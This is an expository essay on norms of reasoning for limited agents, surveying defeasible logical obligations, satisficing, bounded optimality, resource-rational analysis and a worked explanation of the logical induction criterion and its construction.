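De Benedetto and Marra (2024), in *Logical norms as defeasible obligations*, argue that logic directly obliges people in what they believe, but that other considerations can outweigh this obligation. They borrow the idea of a prima facie obligation from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross. If Ana has promised to meet a friend but has to take an injured stranger to hospital, she still has an obligation to keep her promise, though on balance she ought to break it.

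On this account, people have a prima facie obligation to believe whatever follows from their beliefs. They also have prima facie obligations to save time, effort, attention and memory. What a person ought to believe all things considered depends on how these obligations weigh against one another in the situation. "Ought implies can" applies only to this all-things-considered obligation, so the fact that nobody can believe every theorem of arithmetic does not cancel the prima facie obligation that comes from logic.

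De Benedetto and Marra would keep soundness and feasibility separate. On their view, a person in her office has some obligation to infer "I am in my office or all penguins are robots", but doing so would waste her time, so on balance she ought not to. They contrast this with principles that build human limits into the logical norm itself, for example by applying it only to conclusions the person is considering. Cherniak's norm of pragmatic rationality similarly covers only inferences that are feasible and apparently useful.

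This obligation is strange because Ana owes nobody anything for ignoring the penguins, whereas she would owe her friend an explanation if she broke her promise. The account is more natural when a mathematician can't prove a useful theorem, because she has at least missed something worth having.

De Benedetto and Marra's treatment of the preface paradox is less convincing. They say that someone who writes a three-sentence book ought to believe the conjunction of its sentences, while someone who writes a thousand-sentence book may decline because the conjunction exceeds her attention. But a writer with unlimited attention would have just as much reason for doubt, because the evidence for each sentence would still be fallible. They also leave others to work out exactly how to settle conflicts between the obligations, so Ana often cannot use their account to decide whether a particular inference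 is worth the effort.

### What the two sides still disagree about

Separating evaluation from guidance resolves much of the dispute. Smithies does not make the ideal a condition for having beliefs, so Cherniak's complaint that it would leave humans with none does not apply. The two sides also give similar advice. Smithies would have Ana consider the options she can reach by good enough reasoning and choose the one that ranks highest by the ideal standard. Cherniak would have her make the useful inferences that are feasible for her. Both would let her refuse the bet on her house and ignore the penguins.

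Smithies and the minimalists still disagree about a mathematician who accepts the axioms of arithmetic but is undecided about a theorem whose shortest proof is too long for anyone to read. Smithies holds that she falls short of ideal rationality, though nobody could blame her. Minimalists think there is nothing wrong with her rationality and that she lacks a power, much as people lack the power to see infrared light.

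To explain ordinary standards, Smithies starts with the ideal ranking and removes the options beyond human ability, while Cherniak starts with what a finite creature needs its beliefs for. The second-best cases are a problem for anyone who starts from the ideal, because getting closer to it in one respect may not help. But under Cherniak's norm, people should still make *sound* inferences, and whether an inference is sound does not depend on human limits. So both sides use the same logic to identify correct inferences, but they disagree about whether a person who cannot make one of them is less rational for it.

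## Rationality as the best use of limited resources

Ana may have time for only one useful inference before the match starts, and neither Cherniak nor the defenders of the ideal say which one she should make. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have developed another view, on which she should do as well as her resources allow. This standard is a maximum, whereas Cherniak's condition for having beliefs is a minimum. Ana falls short of it whenever she would have done better by using the same brain and the same time differently.

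In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described why someone might want such a standard. Coherence requires certainty about logical truths, so a person who must bet on a remote digit of π should compute it first, even if that costs more than the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would "entail paradox", but could not show it.

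### From good enough to best

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed that people often choose by *satisficing*, which means looking through options until one reaches a threshold called the aspiration level. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions.

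Satisficing can be the way to maximize when searching takes time, though Simon at first thought that people satisfice because they lack the wits to maximize. Suppose a traveller is looking for a room, which is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to her, and each look takes $2 worth of her time. If the best room so far is worth $80, the next has a one in five chance of being better, and if it is better, it will be worth $10 more on average. Another look therefore gains her $2 on average, which equals the value of the time it takes. She should stop at the first room worth $80 or more, so $80 is her aspiration level. If a look took 50 cents' worth of time, her aspiration level should be $90.

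In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good named the general idea *type II rationality*, which is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Ordinary, or "type I", rationality maximizes expected utility without taking deliberation into account. A type II rational gambler does not compute the digit of π when the effort outweighs the prize.

Good applied type II rationality to chess, where each step of deliberation examines one more position. A type II rational player examines whichever series of positions leads to the best move before time runs out. Choosing that series may be harder than choosing a move, since a player often can't tell whether a position is worth examining without examining it.

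### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian avoid this difficulty by evaluating whole programs, not single decisions. They wanted a foundation for artificial intelligence that real machines could satisfy. Their definition is:

l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), where l ranges over the programs that M can run.

M is a machine and **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility when M runs program l in those environments. The "argmax" picks out a program for which this value is highest, and such a program has *bounded optimality*.

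Slow thinking lowers a program's score, because V measures what actually happens. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of those programs does at least as well as every other under tournament rules against a given population of grandmasters. Some program therefore always meets this standard, even though none can be logically omniscient.

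A smaller example from Russell and Subramanian shows how the best program depends on the environment. Three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine must answer after exactly 8 seconds, it should run the 7-second procedure and score 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure meets it only 30% of the time and averages 0.21. The 5-second procedure meets it half the time and averages 0.25, which no sequence of the three can beat.

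They also simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters arriving at random intervals. It ran several neural networks in an order chosen so that a rough answer was ready early and a better one might follow. At six letters a minute, this did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

The definition does not refer to logic, consistency or even belief. A bounded-optimal program may contain contradictions if removing them would make it perform worse overall.

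### Allowing for a faster machine

Finding the very best program for a particular machine is usually too difficult, and a small change in the machine can change the answer. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest score that l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program l qualifies if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

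V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n),

where kM is the same machine running k times as fast. The program may need faster hardware to match its rivals, but only by a fixed factor, and its performance on problems of complexity n₀ or less doesn't count.

This slack makes it possible to build a program that handles unknown deadlines. The program runs the best procedure for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. With the three procedures above, it does nothing, runs the 2-second procedure twice, and then runs the 7-second one. On a machine four times as fast, the answer worth 0.7 is ready after 2.75 seconds. A fourfold speed-up is enough in general, because for any deadline t, one of the trial deadlines lies between t and 2t, and that trial and all the earlier ones together take less than 4t.

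Because of this slack, the standard guarantees little about any particular case. Russell and Subramanian would be content with such a program "unless *k* were enormous", but the definition sets no limit on k. It also sets no limit on n₀, so a program can qualify and still do badly on every problem it ever meets. The logical induction criterion similarly tolerates poor early performance.

### When one more step is worth its cost

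Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to the human mind. In simplified form, their formula for the best heuristic to use on a single occasion is:

h* = argmax [expected utility of the result − expected cost of thinking], where h ranges over the heuristics that the person's brain can carry out.

What a person gives up by using the heuristic depends on how long it takes, how much of the mind it occupies, and what else they could have done with that time and attention.

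Suppose Ana is deciding whether to book a table at the pub. A booking costs a non-refundable $4, and turning up at a full pub without one would spoil an evening worth $10 to her. Before she thinks about it, she gives "the pub will be full" a probability of 0.3. Her expected loss from not booking is then 0.3 × $10 = $3, which is less than the $4 booking fee, so if she decides without thinking further, she should not book.

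She could instead try to infer from the forecast and the fixture list whether the pub will be full. Suppose a quick attempt gives the right answer nine times out of ten, and a check that takes just as long exposes any mistake. If she makes only the quick attempt, there is a 34% chance that she concludes the pub will be full and pays $4, which comes to $1.36 on average. There is also a 3% chance that the pub is full but she concludes it won't be, which costs 30 cents on average. Her expected loss falls from $3 to $1.66, so the attempt is worth making if it costs her less than $1.34.

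| What Ana does | Expected loss before the cost of thinking | Total at 20 cents a step | Total at 50 cents a step | Total at $1.50 a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't think or book | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | **$3.00** |
| Makes a quick attempt | $1.66 | $1.86 | $2.16 | $3.16 |
| Checks only if the answer is "full" | $1.38 | $1.65 | **$2.05** | $3.39 |
| Always checks | $1.20 | **$1.60** | $2.20 | $4.20 |

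The cheapest choice in each case is in bold. At 50 cents a step, Ana should check before spending money on a table but not before deciding to do without one. An answer of "full" is wrong about one time in five, and "not full" less than one time in twenty. The formula adds to Cherniak's norm a measure of how useful an inference has to be.

Judging the steps one at a time is risky. If Ana has to infer that the match will be off before she can infer that the pub will be full, the first conclusion alone may not change her mind about the table. Someone who weighed only its immediate benefit would never take that step. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed in 2005 that people choose their mental steps in this short-sighted way, and Lieder and Griffiths report that the model predicted how people searched for information in a simple experiment.

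### Are people resource-rational, and should they be?

Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality as reasoning and deciding by the strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths are less consistent. In one passage they describe resource rationality as a method for building psychological models and deny that it is a new standard for assessing human judgement. Elsewhere they call it a more realistic normative standard and suggest that psychologists should count something as a cognitive bias only if it violates resource rationality.

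This method has had some success. In experiments on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, although they chose the same mental step as the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. When people had to judge quickly which way most of a set of dots were moving, they gathered more evidence than was optimal, which goes against the common complaint that people think too little.

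Using the method to defend human rationality is harder. A researcher who finds that people depart from the optimum is supposed to revise the assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes, then try again. With enough freedom to revise them, the researcher could make almost any mistake look optimal. If Ana never checks her conclusions, for example, the researcher could assume that checking is very tiring for her. Lieder and Griffiths recognize this problem and recommend measuring mental limits independently, but they admit that this is still difficult. Without such measurements in a given case, a good fit between the model and people's behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour is rational.

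### Deciding how much to think

Working out the table above takes longer than working out whether the pub will be full. Perhaps Ana should first have considered whether the calculation was worth doing, but that would have taken time too. Deciding how much to think also requires thinking, and if every such decision needs another to justify it, she can never begin. Philosophers call this the regress problem.

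Cherniak raises the regress problem for inquiry in general, including experiments and searches of one's own memory, as well as for inferences. An agent must choose inquiries better than chance, but it can't learn what an inquiry is worth by completing it, because by then it has already made the choice. Immanuel Kant had concluded that nobody can judge the usefulness of an inquiry in advance, and that too much curiosity does less harm than demanding proof of usefulness first. Cherniak replies that people often have some idea in advance, for example of whether a field is relevant to their current project. He ends the regress for human beings by appealing to natural selection, as he did for inferences.

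Lieder and Griffiths give a similar answer. Evolution, childhood development and learning have left people with rules that work well for most decisions, and people use those rules instead of solving the formula for h* before they think.

Both answers rely on the fact that a program can be optimal without working out that it is. For example, always looking four moves ahead may be the best a chess program can do, even if it never compares four with three or five. If a program does spend time deciding how long to think, that time counts in its score like any other. The definition of bounded optimality therefore involves no regress.

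But a program can also be optimal by luck. Imagine a machine whose only task is to name, as fast as possible, a digit of π that nobody has computed. One of the ten programs that print a single digit and stop is bounded-optimal, and it does no mathematics. Adding more questions doesn't help, because a program can store the answers, and eight megabytes can hold about 20 million digits. Averaging over many possible environments doesn't help either, because the digits of π are the same in all of them. A careful reasoner who gives each digit a probability of one in ten, and declines to bet much on any of them, scores worse than the lucky program. On questions like this, bounded optimality rewards knowing the mathematical facts in advance, much as logical omniscience does.

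The asymptotic version excludes some of these cases, because no finite list of answers can cover problems that get harder without limit. But every reasoner faces a limited number of questions, so the difficulty remains.

One could instead evaluate programs by their expected performance given what somebody knows, and Lieder and Griffiths offer a version of their formula that uses only the available information about the environment. Applying this to the digit of π would require reasonable probabilities for the ten possible digits before anyone has done the computation. Coherent probabilities can't fill this role, because they give the correct digit a probability of 1. The resource view therefore needs an account of reasonable uncertainty about mathematics, which it does not supply.

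### Thorstad's two paradoxes

Thorstad treats the regress as one of two paradoxes of bounded rationality. The other, the problem of rational irrationality, is that a sensible way of deciding can lead to a foolish decision. The traveller who satisfices might reject a $100 room that is excellent except that it is six miles from the conference, and then book a barely adequate one for nearly $150. She would probably change her mind if someone showed her both. The economist Frank Knight accepted in 1921 that when deliberation isn't worth the effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational", a conclusion Thorstad would like to avoid.

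Simon's solution was to call behaviour rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, so the booking was rational if satisficing was appropriate. Thorstad objects with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Experiments suggest that these people manage their thinking fairly well. They are slower and less confident than on versions of the puzzle without the tempting wrong answer, and a person who rightly avoids double-checking everything will miss some errors. If managing their thinking rationally were enough to make their answer rational, "10 cents" would be a rational answer. It seems better to say that they managed their thinking rationally but still reasoned badly.

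Another solution is to lower the standard, so that any good enough action is rational. Thorstad takes a counterexample from the philosopher Michael Slote, in which a woman sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could have got more with no extra delay, risk or effort. She seems to have no good reason to turn down the extra money. Thorstad mentions Cherniak as another philosopher who lowers the standard, but notes that Cherniak mainly wanted to say when a creature has beliefs at all. The house example is not an objection to that project.

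Thorstad's own proposal, *level separation*, is to judge actions, ways of deliberating and ways of choosing how to deliberate separately, each by whether it is the best available. Satisficing may have the highest expected utility among ways of choosing a room, because the other ways take more effort. That effort doesn't count when comparing the rooms themselves, and the traveller's room was not the best available. She deliberated rationally but booked irrationally, and these judgments are compatible because the first is about her method and the second is about her action.

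The same reasoning is supposed to remove the regress. Ana faces one problem about whether to book, another about how to decide, and perhaps a third about how to choose a method of deciding. Each problem has a best option whether or not she has solved the others. At higher levels the best option is usually to do nothing, and people may have no real choice at those levels anyway. Where they do control their thinking, they seem to rely largely on feelings of confidence or unease, which take little effort.

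Thorstad adds that philosophers should pay at least as much attention to how people decide as to what they decide. A mother busy finding money for food and heating may borrow too much because she has no attention left for next year's repayments. Thorstad calls the loan irrational but the way she divided her attention rational. Anyone who thinks people deserve to lose their homes only through their own irrational choices has to decide whether to judge her by the loan or by how she divided her attention.

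Level separation removes the contradiction but brings back much of the ideal standard. Thorstad agrees that nobody can be required to use a decision method beyond their abilities. Yet if an action is rational only when it is the best one available, a chess player may have to find a move that only such a method would reveal. Judging the move by the player's own probabilities could avoid this, but then we need to know which probabilities a player with limited time ought to have. Level separation does not settle the dispute between Smithies and Cherniak on that question.

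### An optimum that nobody can find

The main objection to the resource view is that finding the best program may be as hard as meeting the ideal it replaces. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they cannot yet name the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer. Even arranging a fixed set of procedures in the best order can be difficult. John Binder showed in 1994 that an algorithm may need exponentially many questions if it can learn about the likely deadlines only by asking about one moment at a time. Russell and Subramanian prove that a learning method can, with high probability, come close to the optimum, but their proof covers only a simple class of programs that run one procedure after another.

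Defenders of the resource view can say that it at least respects "ought implies can", since the machine is able to run its best program. But this is true only in the sense that a burglar can open a combination lock when he is able to make every turn but doesn't know the sequence. If this is enough for "can", then Ana can also name an unknown digit of π. If it isn't, the resource view, like the ideal, asks for something people cannot do.

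The optimum also depends on things unrelated to how well a person reasons. When thinking costs $1.50 a step, Ana does best not to think and not to book. If the landlord then cuts the booking fee to $2, she does best to book without thinking, so her old habit is no longer optimal although nothing about her has changed. What she wants matters as well. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people can have shallow and fragmented beliefs about astronomy or philosophy and still be resource-rational, because such beliefs rarely affect anything that evolution or experience rewards. They also list wishful thinking among the biases that limited resources might explain. A person could then use their mind as well as possible and still believe many things that their evidence counts against. Many philosophers would say that such a person forms beliefs badly, even though they are good at getting what they want.

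The view is more useful for comparing methods than for identifying the best one. If each step costs 50 cents, Ana can see that checking only when the answer is "full" is better than always checking, even though a method she has never considered may be better than both.

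## Logical induction: no efficient trader can exploit the reasoner

The resource view needs reasonable probabilities for mathematical claims that nobody has checked, such as one in ten for each possible value of a digit far into the decimal expansion of π. These probabilities can't be coherent, because coherence requires certainty about the correct digit.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, proposes a standard for such probabilities. The five worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and wanted a theory of reasoning that would help scientists design reliable AI systems. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents their standard as one answer to how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

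Logical induction starts from the Dutch book argument, in which a bookie can exploit anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that he knows. The philosophers Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Ellery Eells, in 1990, had called for a weaker test. Garrabrant and colleagues restrict the bookie to polynomial-time strategies and ignore winnings that stay below some fixed limit.

### A new table of prices every day

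Suppose Ana keeps a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence of arithmetic. Each day she fills in a new column with prices between 0 and 1. As in the Dutch book argument, she will buy or sell any number of shares in a sentence at that day's price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every price must be a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), and a computer program must be able to produce the sequence of columns. In the version that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, each column has only finitely many prices above 0.

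The spreadsheet separates what Ana already believes from what she could work out. She knows at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but for a long row of ones she would have to count. Her belief about the long sentence on a given day is the price in that day's column. The "days" are stages of a calculation, and each stage can take more computing than the one before.

Ana also has a source of proofs. A *deductive process* is a program that produces a finite list of sentences each day and never removes any. For example, the list for day n could contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Ana's task is to set sensible prices for sentences that aren't on the list yet.

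### The worlds that remain possible

Garrabrant and colleagues judge trades by what they would be worth in different *worlds*. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. The worlds that matter on day n are those that obey the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if" and make every sentence on that day's list true. As the list grows, it permanently rules out more worlds.

Many of the remaining worlds are mathematically impossible. Each world assigns a truth value to a sentence about all numbers as a single unit, so "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" can be true in a world where "100 is the sum of two primes" is false. That world remains until the deductive process lists something that excludes this combination. Ana therefore doesn't have to know which worlds are really possible, knowledge that would make her logically omniscient.

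### Traders

A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n is a formula that gives the number of shares to buy or sell in each of finitely many sentences. The formula can use all prices through day n, and a program must be able to write the formula out in time polynomial in n.

The formula may combine prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by any number that is at least 1. Every such formula is continuous, so a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the trade.

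Suppose Ana prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence and sells three of the second and one of the third. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so the trade costs $2.47. In a world where 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth $4. If Goldbach's conjecture is also true, the trader owes $1 on the share it sold and gains 53 cents overall. If the conjecture is false, it owes nothing and gains $1.53. In the worlds where 1 + 1 ≠ 2, it loses $6.47 if the conjecture is true and $5.47 if it is false, but the deductive process rules out these worlds as soon as it lists "1 + 1 = 2".

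A trader can also profit without any opinion on whether a sentence is true. If a sentence s is 3 cents cheaper than "not not s", a trader can buy 0.03 shares of s and sell 0.03 shares of "not not s". The payoffs cancel out in every world, and the trader keeps a profit of about a tenth of a cent.

### What counts as exploitation

Let Pᵢ(s) be the price of sentence s on day i, and let Tᵢ(s) be the number of shares in s that the trader buys on that day, with a negative number for sales. Let W(s) be 1 if s is true in world W and 0 if it is false. By the end of day n, the trader's net worth in world W is

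worth(n, W) = the sum of Tᵢ(s) × (W(s) − Pᵢ(s)), over all sentences s and all days i up to n.

The trader *exploits* the prices if these numbers, taken over every day n and every world still possible on day n, are bounded below but not above. In other words, its losses never exceed some fixed amount, but its gains have no limit.

For example, suppose Ana prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the deductive process first lists the sentence on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. After nine days, it has lost $4.50 in the worlds where the sentence is false. On day 10 the listing rules out those worlds, and the trader's ten shares are worth $5 more than it paid for them. It then gains another 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits her prices.

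A trader can exploit Ana even if nobody ever learns whether the sentence is true. Let d be "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is even", and suppose that on infinitely many days Ana gives both d and "not d" a price of 0.40. If p and q are the two prices on a given day, let the trader buy

5 × max(0, 1 − p − q)

shares of each. This formula is continuous and quick to write down. The trader buys one share of each when both prices are 0.40, and nothing when the prices add up to 1 or more. The table follows it for five days.

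| Day | Prices of d and "not d" | Shares of each bought | Shares of each held | Total paid | Worth if d is true | Worth if d is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.40 | 1 | 1 | $0.80 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1 | $0.80 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.40 | 1 | 2 | $1.60 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.5 | 2.5 | $2.05 | $0.45 | $0.45 |
| 5 | 0.40, 0.40 | 1 | 3.5 | $2.85 | $0.65 | $0.65 |

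The last two columns agree because exactly one of d and "not d" is true in every world, so one share of each is worth $1 in total. The trader's worth never falls below zero, and it rises by 20 cents on every day when both prices are 0.40. Since there are infinitely many such days, it eventually passes any limit. If Ana had made this mistake on only a million days and kept the two prices summing to 1 from then on, the trader's worth would have stopped at $200,000, and the trader would not have exploited her.

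In this example the trader takes no risk, because the definition of a world includes the rule for "not". In a draft from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues also allowed worlds in which d and "not d" are both false. In such a world the trader is down 80 cents after one purchase and $8 after ten. It still exploits Ana, because the deductive process excludes these worlds after finitely many days. The final definition is simpler, but it assumes propositional logic from the first day when valuing the trader's holdings.

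To exploit the reasoner, a trader must have unlimited possible gains but limited possible losses. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor disprove some sentence u, so worlds where u is true and worlds where u is false both remain possible forever. A trader that buys a share of u every day at 50 cents could gain without limit if u is true, but it could also lose without limit if u is false. The definition doesn't count this gamble as exploitation.

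But suppose Ana's price for u halves every day, from 50 cents to 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on. A trader that buys one share a day never spends more than $1 in total. After 30 days it holds 30 shares, so its net worth is more than $29 in the worlds where u is true. This counts as exploitation even though the deductive process will never show that u is true and nobody will ever pay the trader. A trader needs only a possible profit that grows without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed limit, not the guaranteed profit that a Dutch book gives a bookie.

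A sequence of prices meets the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Such a sequence is called a *logical inductor*. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains that an efficient bookie cannot make arbitrarily large amounts of money from such a reasoner without taking arbitrarily large risks. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, write that the choice of polynomial time is "not crucial". They use this one criterion to derive many results about the patterns that a logical inductor's prices come to reflect.

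### Sentences about their own prices

Traders' strategies have to be continuous because some sentences are about Ana's prices. A program computes her prices, and arithmetic can describe what programs do. So we can use a technique of Gödel's to write a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents".

No price for this sentence is right. If Ana prices it at 30 cents, the sentence is true, so anyone who buys a share gains 70 cents. If she prices it at 90 cents, or at exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so anyone who sells a share gains the full price.

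A trader that bought one share if the price was below 50 cents and otherwise sold one would gain at least 50 cents whatever Ana did. There is a sentence of this kind for every day, so the trader could keep making this profit. If it waited for the deductive process to settle each sentence before trading on another, it would never risk more than 50 cents. It would exploit any prices that a program could produce, so no program could meet the criterion.

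This strategy is not continuous, because it jumps from buying a share to selling one when the price reaches 50 cents. A permitted trader has to switch gradually. For example, it could buy a share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and buy 100 × (0.50 − price) shares in between, where a negative number means selling. It then trades nothing at 50 cents. Another trader might sell at 50 cents because the sentence is false at that price, but if it buys at some lower price, it must trade nothing at some price in between.

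Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for such sentences approach the figure each sentence mentions. For example, if each sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 80 cents, the prices approach 80 cents, and they get so close that no efficient trader can reliably predict whether a price will be above or below it.

"Logical Induction" illustrates this with a brain scanner that can read a person's probabilities exactly. Ana's friend has one, and asks her how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, she will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If she becomes nearly certain that she will, her probability is above 80%, and the claim will be false if it stays there. If she becomes confident that she won't, her probability is below 80%, which would make the claim true. As ten o'clock approaches, her probability settles so near 80% that she can't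 tell whether the scanner will show it below that number.

Ana could meet the criterion and still lose money to the friend. If he can read her price exactly and react to the smallest difference, he can always take the winning side of the bet. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can see prices, which excludes someone like him. He would beat every reasoner whose prices come from a program, so losing to him is little evidence that Ana reasons badly.

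### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some program produces prices that meet the criterion. The program combines all the efficient traders into one, works out what this combined trader would do at different prices, and chooses prices at which the trader can gain almost nothing.

**Listing the traders.** The program first needs a list of all the efficient traders. No general procedure can identify which programs run in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues pair every program with every polynomial. A program paired with n³ + 5 gets n³ + 5 steps to write out its strategy for day n. If it doesn't finish in time, or produces something that isn't a strategy, it makes no trades that day. The resulting list contains all the efficient traders and nothing else.

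**Limiting traders' losses.** For each trader on the list, the program makes versions with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down each version's trades so that its losses can't exceed its budget in any world that is still possible. Suppose the $1 version has lost 60 cents in some world, and today's trade would lose another 80 cents there. It has only 40 cents left in that world, so the program halves the trade. If another world requires a larger cut, the program makes that cut instead. A trader that exploits the prices has bounded losses, so some budget is large enough that the program never scales down its trades.

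**Combining them.** The program adds all these versions together to form the combined trader. The kth trader on the list joins on day k, and its version with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. Because of these weights, all the versions together can lose at most

1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2 dollars.

If the tenth trader exploited the prices without ever losing as much as $5, its $5 version would have a weight of 1/32,768. That fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, and the other versions could reduce it by at most $2. So if any efficient trader exploits the prices, the combined trader does too. In a comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham calls the combined trader a "super-bookie". It is not an efficient trader itself, but a program can still compute its trades.

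**Setting the prices.** The program now has to find prices at which the combined trader can't profit. Suppose first that the trader trades in only one sentence. We can adjust any price for that sentence by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, or subtracting the number it would sell. A result above 1 becomes 1, and a result below 0 becomes 0. This adjustment can't lower a price of 0 or raise a price of 1. Since it is also continuous, it must leave some price unchanged.

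At the unchanged price, the combined trader either doesn't trade, buys at $1, or sells at $0. It can't gain in any of these cases, because a share is never worth less than $0 or more than $1. To show that such prices exist for several sentences at once, Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem. It implies that a continuous rule for adjusting a finite list of prices leaves at least one list unchanged, provided the prices are between 0 and 1 both before and after the adjustment. Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, calls such prices the trader's "fair prices".

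For example, suppose the combined trader consists of just three equally weighted traders, which trade in d and "not d" at prices p and q:

- One buys 5 × (1 − p − q) shares of each when p + q is below 1.
- Another sells 5 × (p + q − 1) shares of each when p + q is above 1.
- The third buys 0.5 − p shares of d, or sells if this number is negative.

Together they buy 5 × (1 − p − q) + 0.5 − p shares of d and 5 × (1 − p − q) shares of "not d". Both totals are zero only if p and q are both 0.5, so these are the prices the program needs. None of the three traders contains any information about the digit.

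Brouwer's theorem shows only that suitable prices exist, and they may not be rational numbers. The program therefore goes through the finite tables of rational prices one by one until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain no more than 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Continuity guarantees that rational prices close enough to the prices given by Brouwer's theorem will pass this test. Each test takes finite time because the combined trader trades in only finitely many sentences on any one day.

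The combined trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, 12.5 cents on the third and so on. Its total gain never exceeds $1, so it does not exploit the prices, and therefore no efficient trader does.

The draft by Garrabrant and colleagues gives a more intuitive explanation. When the combined trader buys and sells nothing, every share one trader buys comes from the others, so traders can profit only at one another's expense. Traders that keep losing soon use up their budgets and have little effect on prices, while successful ones can trade larger amounts.

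The proof guarantees that an efficient trader's gains are finite, but they can still be very large. The tenth trader's $5 version has a weight of 1/32,768. The combined trader can gain at most $1, and all the other versions together can lose at most $2, so this version can gain as much as 3 × 32,768 = $98,304 without violating either limit. For the hundredth trader's $1 version, the same calculation gives about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. A strategy late in the list may therefore make an enormous profit before the prices adjust to it.

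### How long the program takes

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal". They don't give a figure, because the running time depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the rational numbers. Even if the combined trader trades in only 20 sentences and whole-cent prices are precise enough, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible tables of prices to search, and the program may have to test each one against more than a million combinations of true and false. On later days it has to consider more traders and meet a stricter limit on their gains.

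Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend anyone to run the program. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, but its idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope their method will be useful in the same way. They suggest choosing a narrow subject and a few very fast traders, then using standard numerical methods to find approximately stable prices. As of 2016, they had not tested this approach.

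The program also cannot concentrate on a particular question, and a faster computer would not change that. If Ana wanted to know about Goldbach's conjecture, she would have no obvious way to make the program spend its time on related sentences. Similarly, a logical inductor can give a probability for Savage's remote digit of π, but Ana would still need something like the resource view to decide whether to compute the digit before betting.

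## Requirements now and requirements in the limit

Cherniak's minimal conditions apply to an agent during its actual lifetime. The man who lives below the dam has to draw some useful conclusions in that time to have any beliefs at all. The logical induction criterion instead applies to an infinite sequence of price tables, and the results that Garrabrant and colleagues derive from it hold only after some unknown number of days.

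### What a logical inductor learns

A logical inductor's price for any sentence converges to a limit. Suppose instead that Ana's price for some sentence keeps falling to 40 cents and rising to 60 cents forever. A trader can buy one share each time the price is at 40 cents or below and sell it when the price reaches 60 cents. It gains at least 20 cents each time, without needing to know when the price will move or whether the sentence is true. It never holds more than one share, so it can never be down by more than 40 cents, while its total gains have no limit. A trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would also profit every round, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting her.

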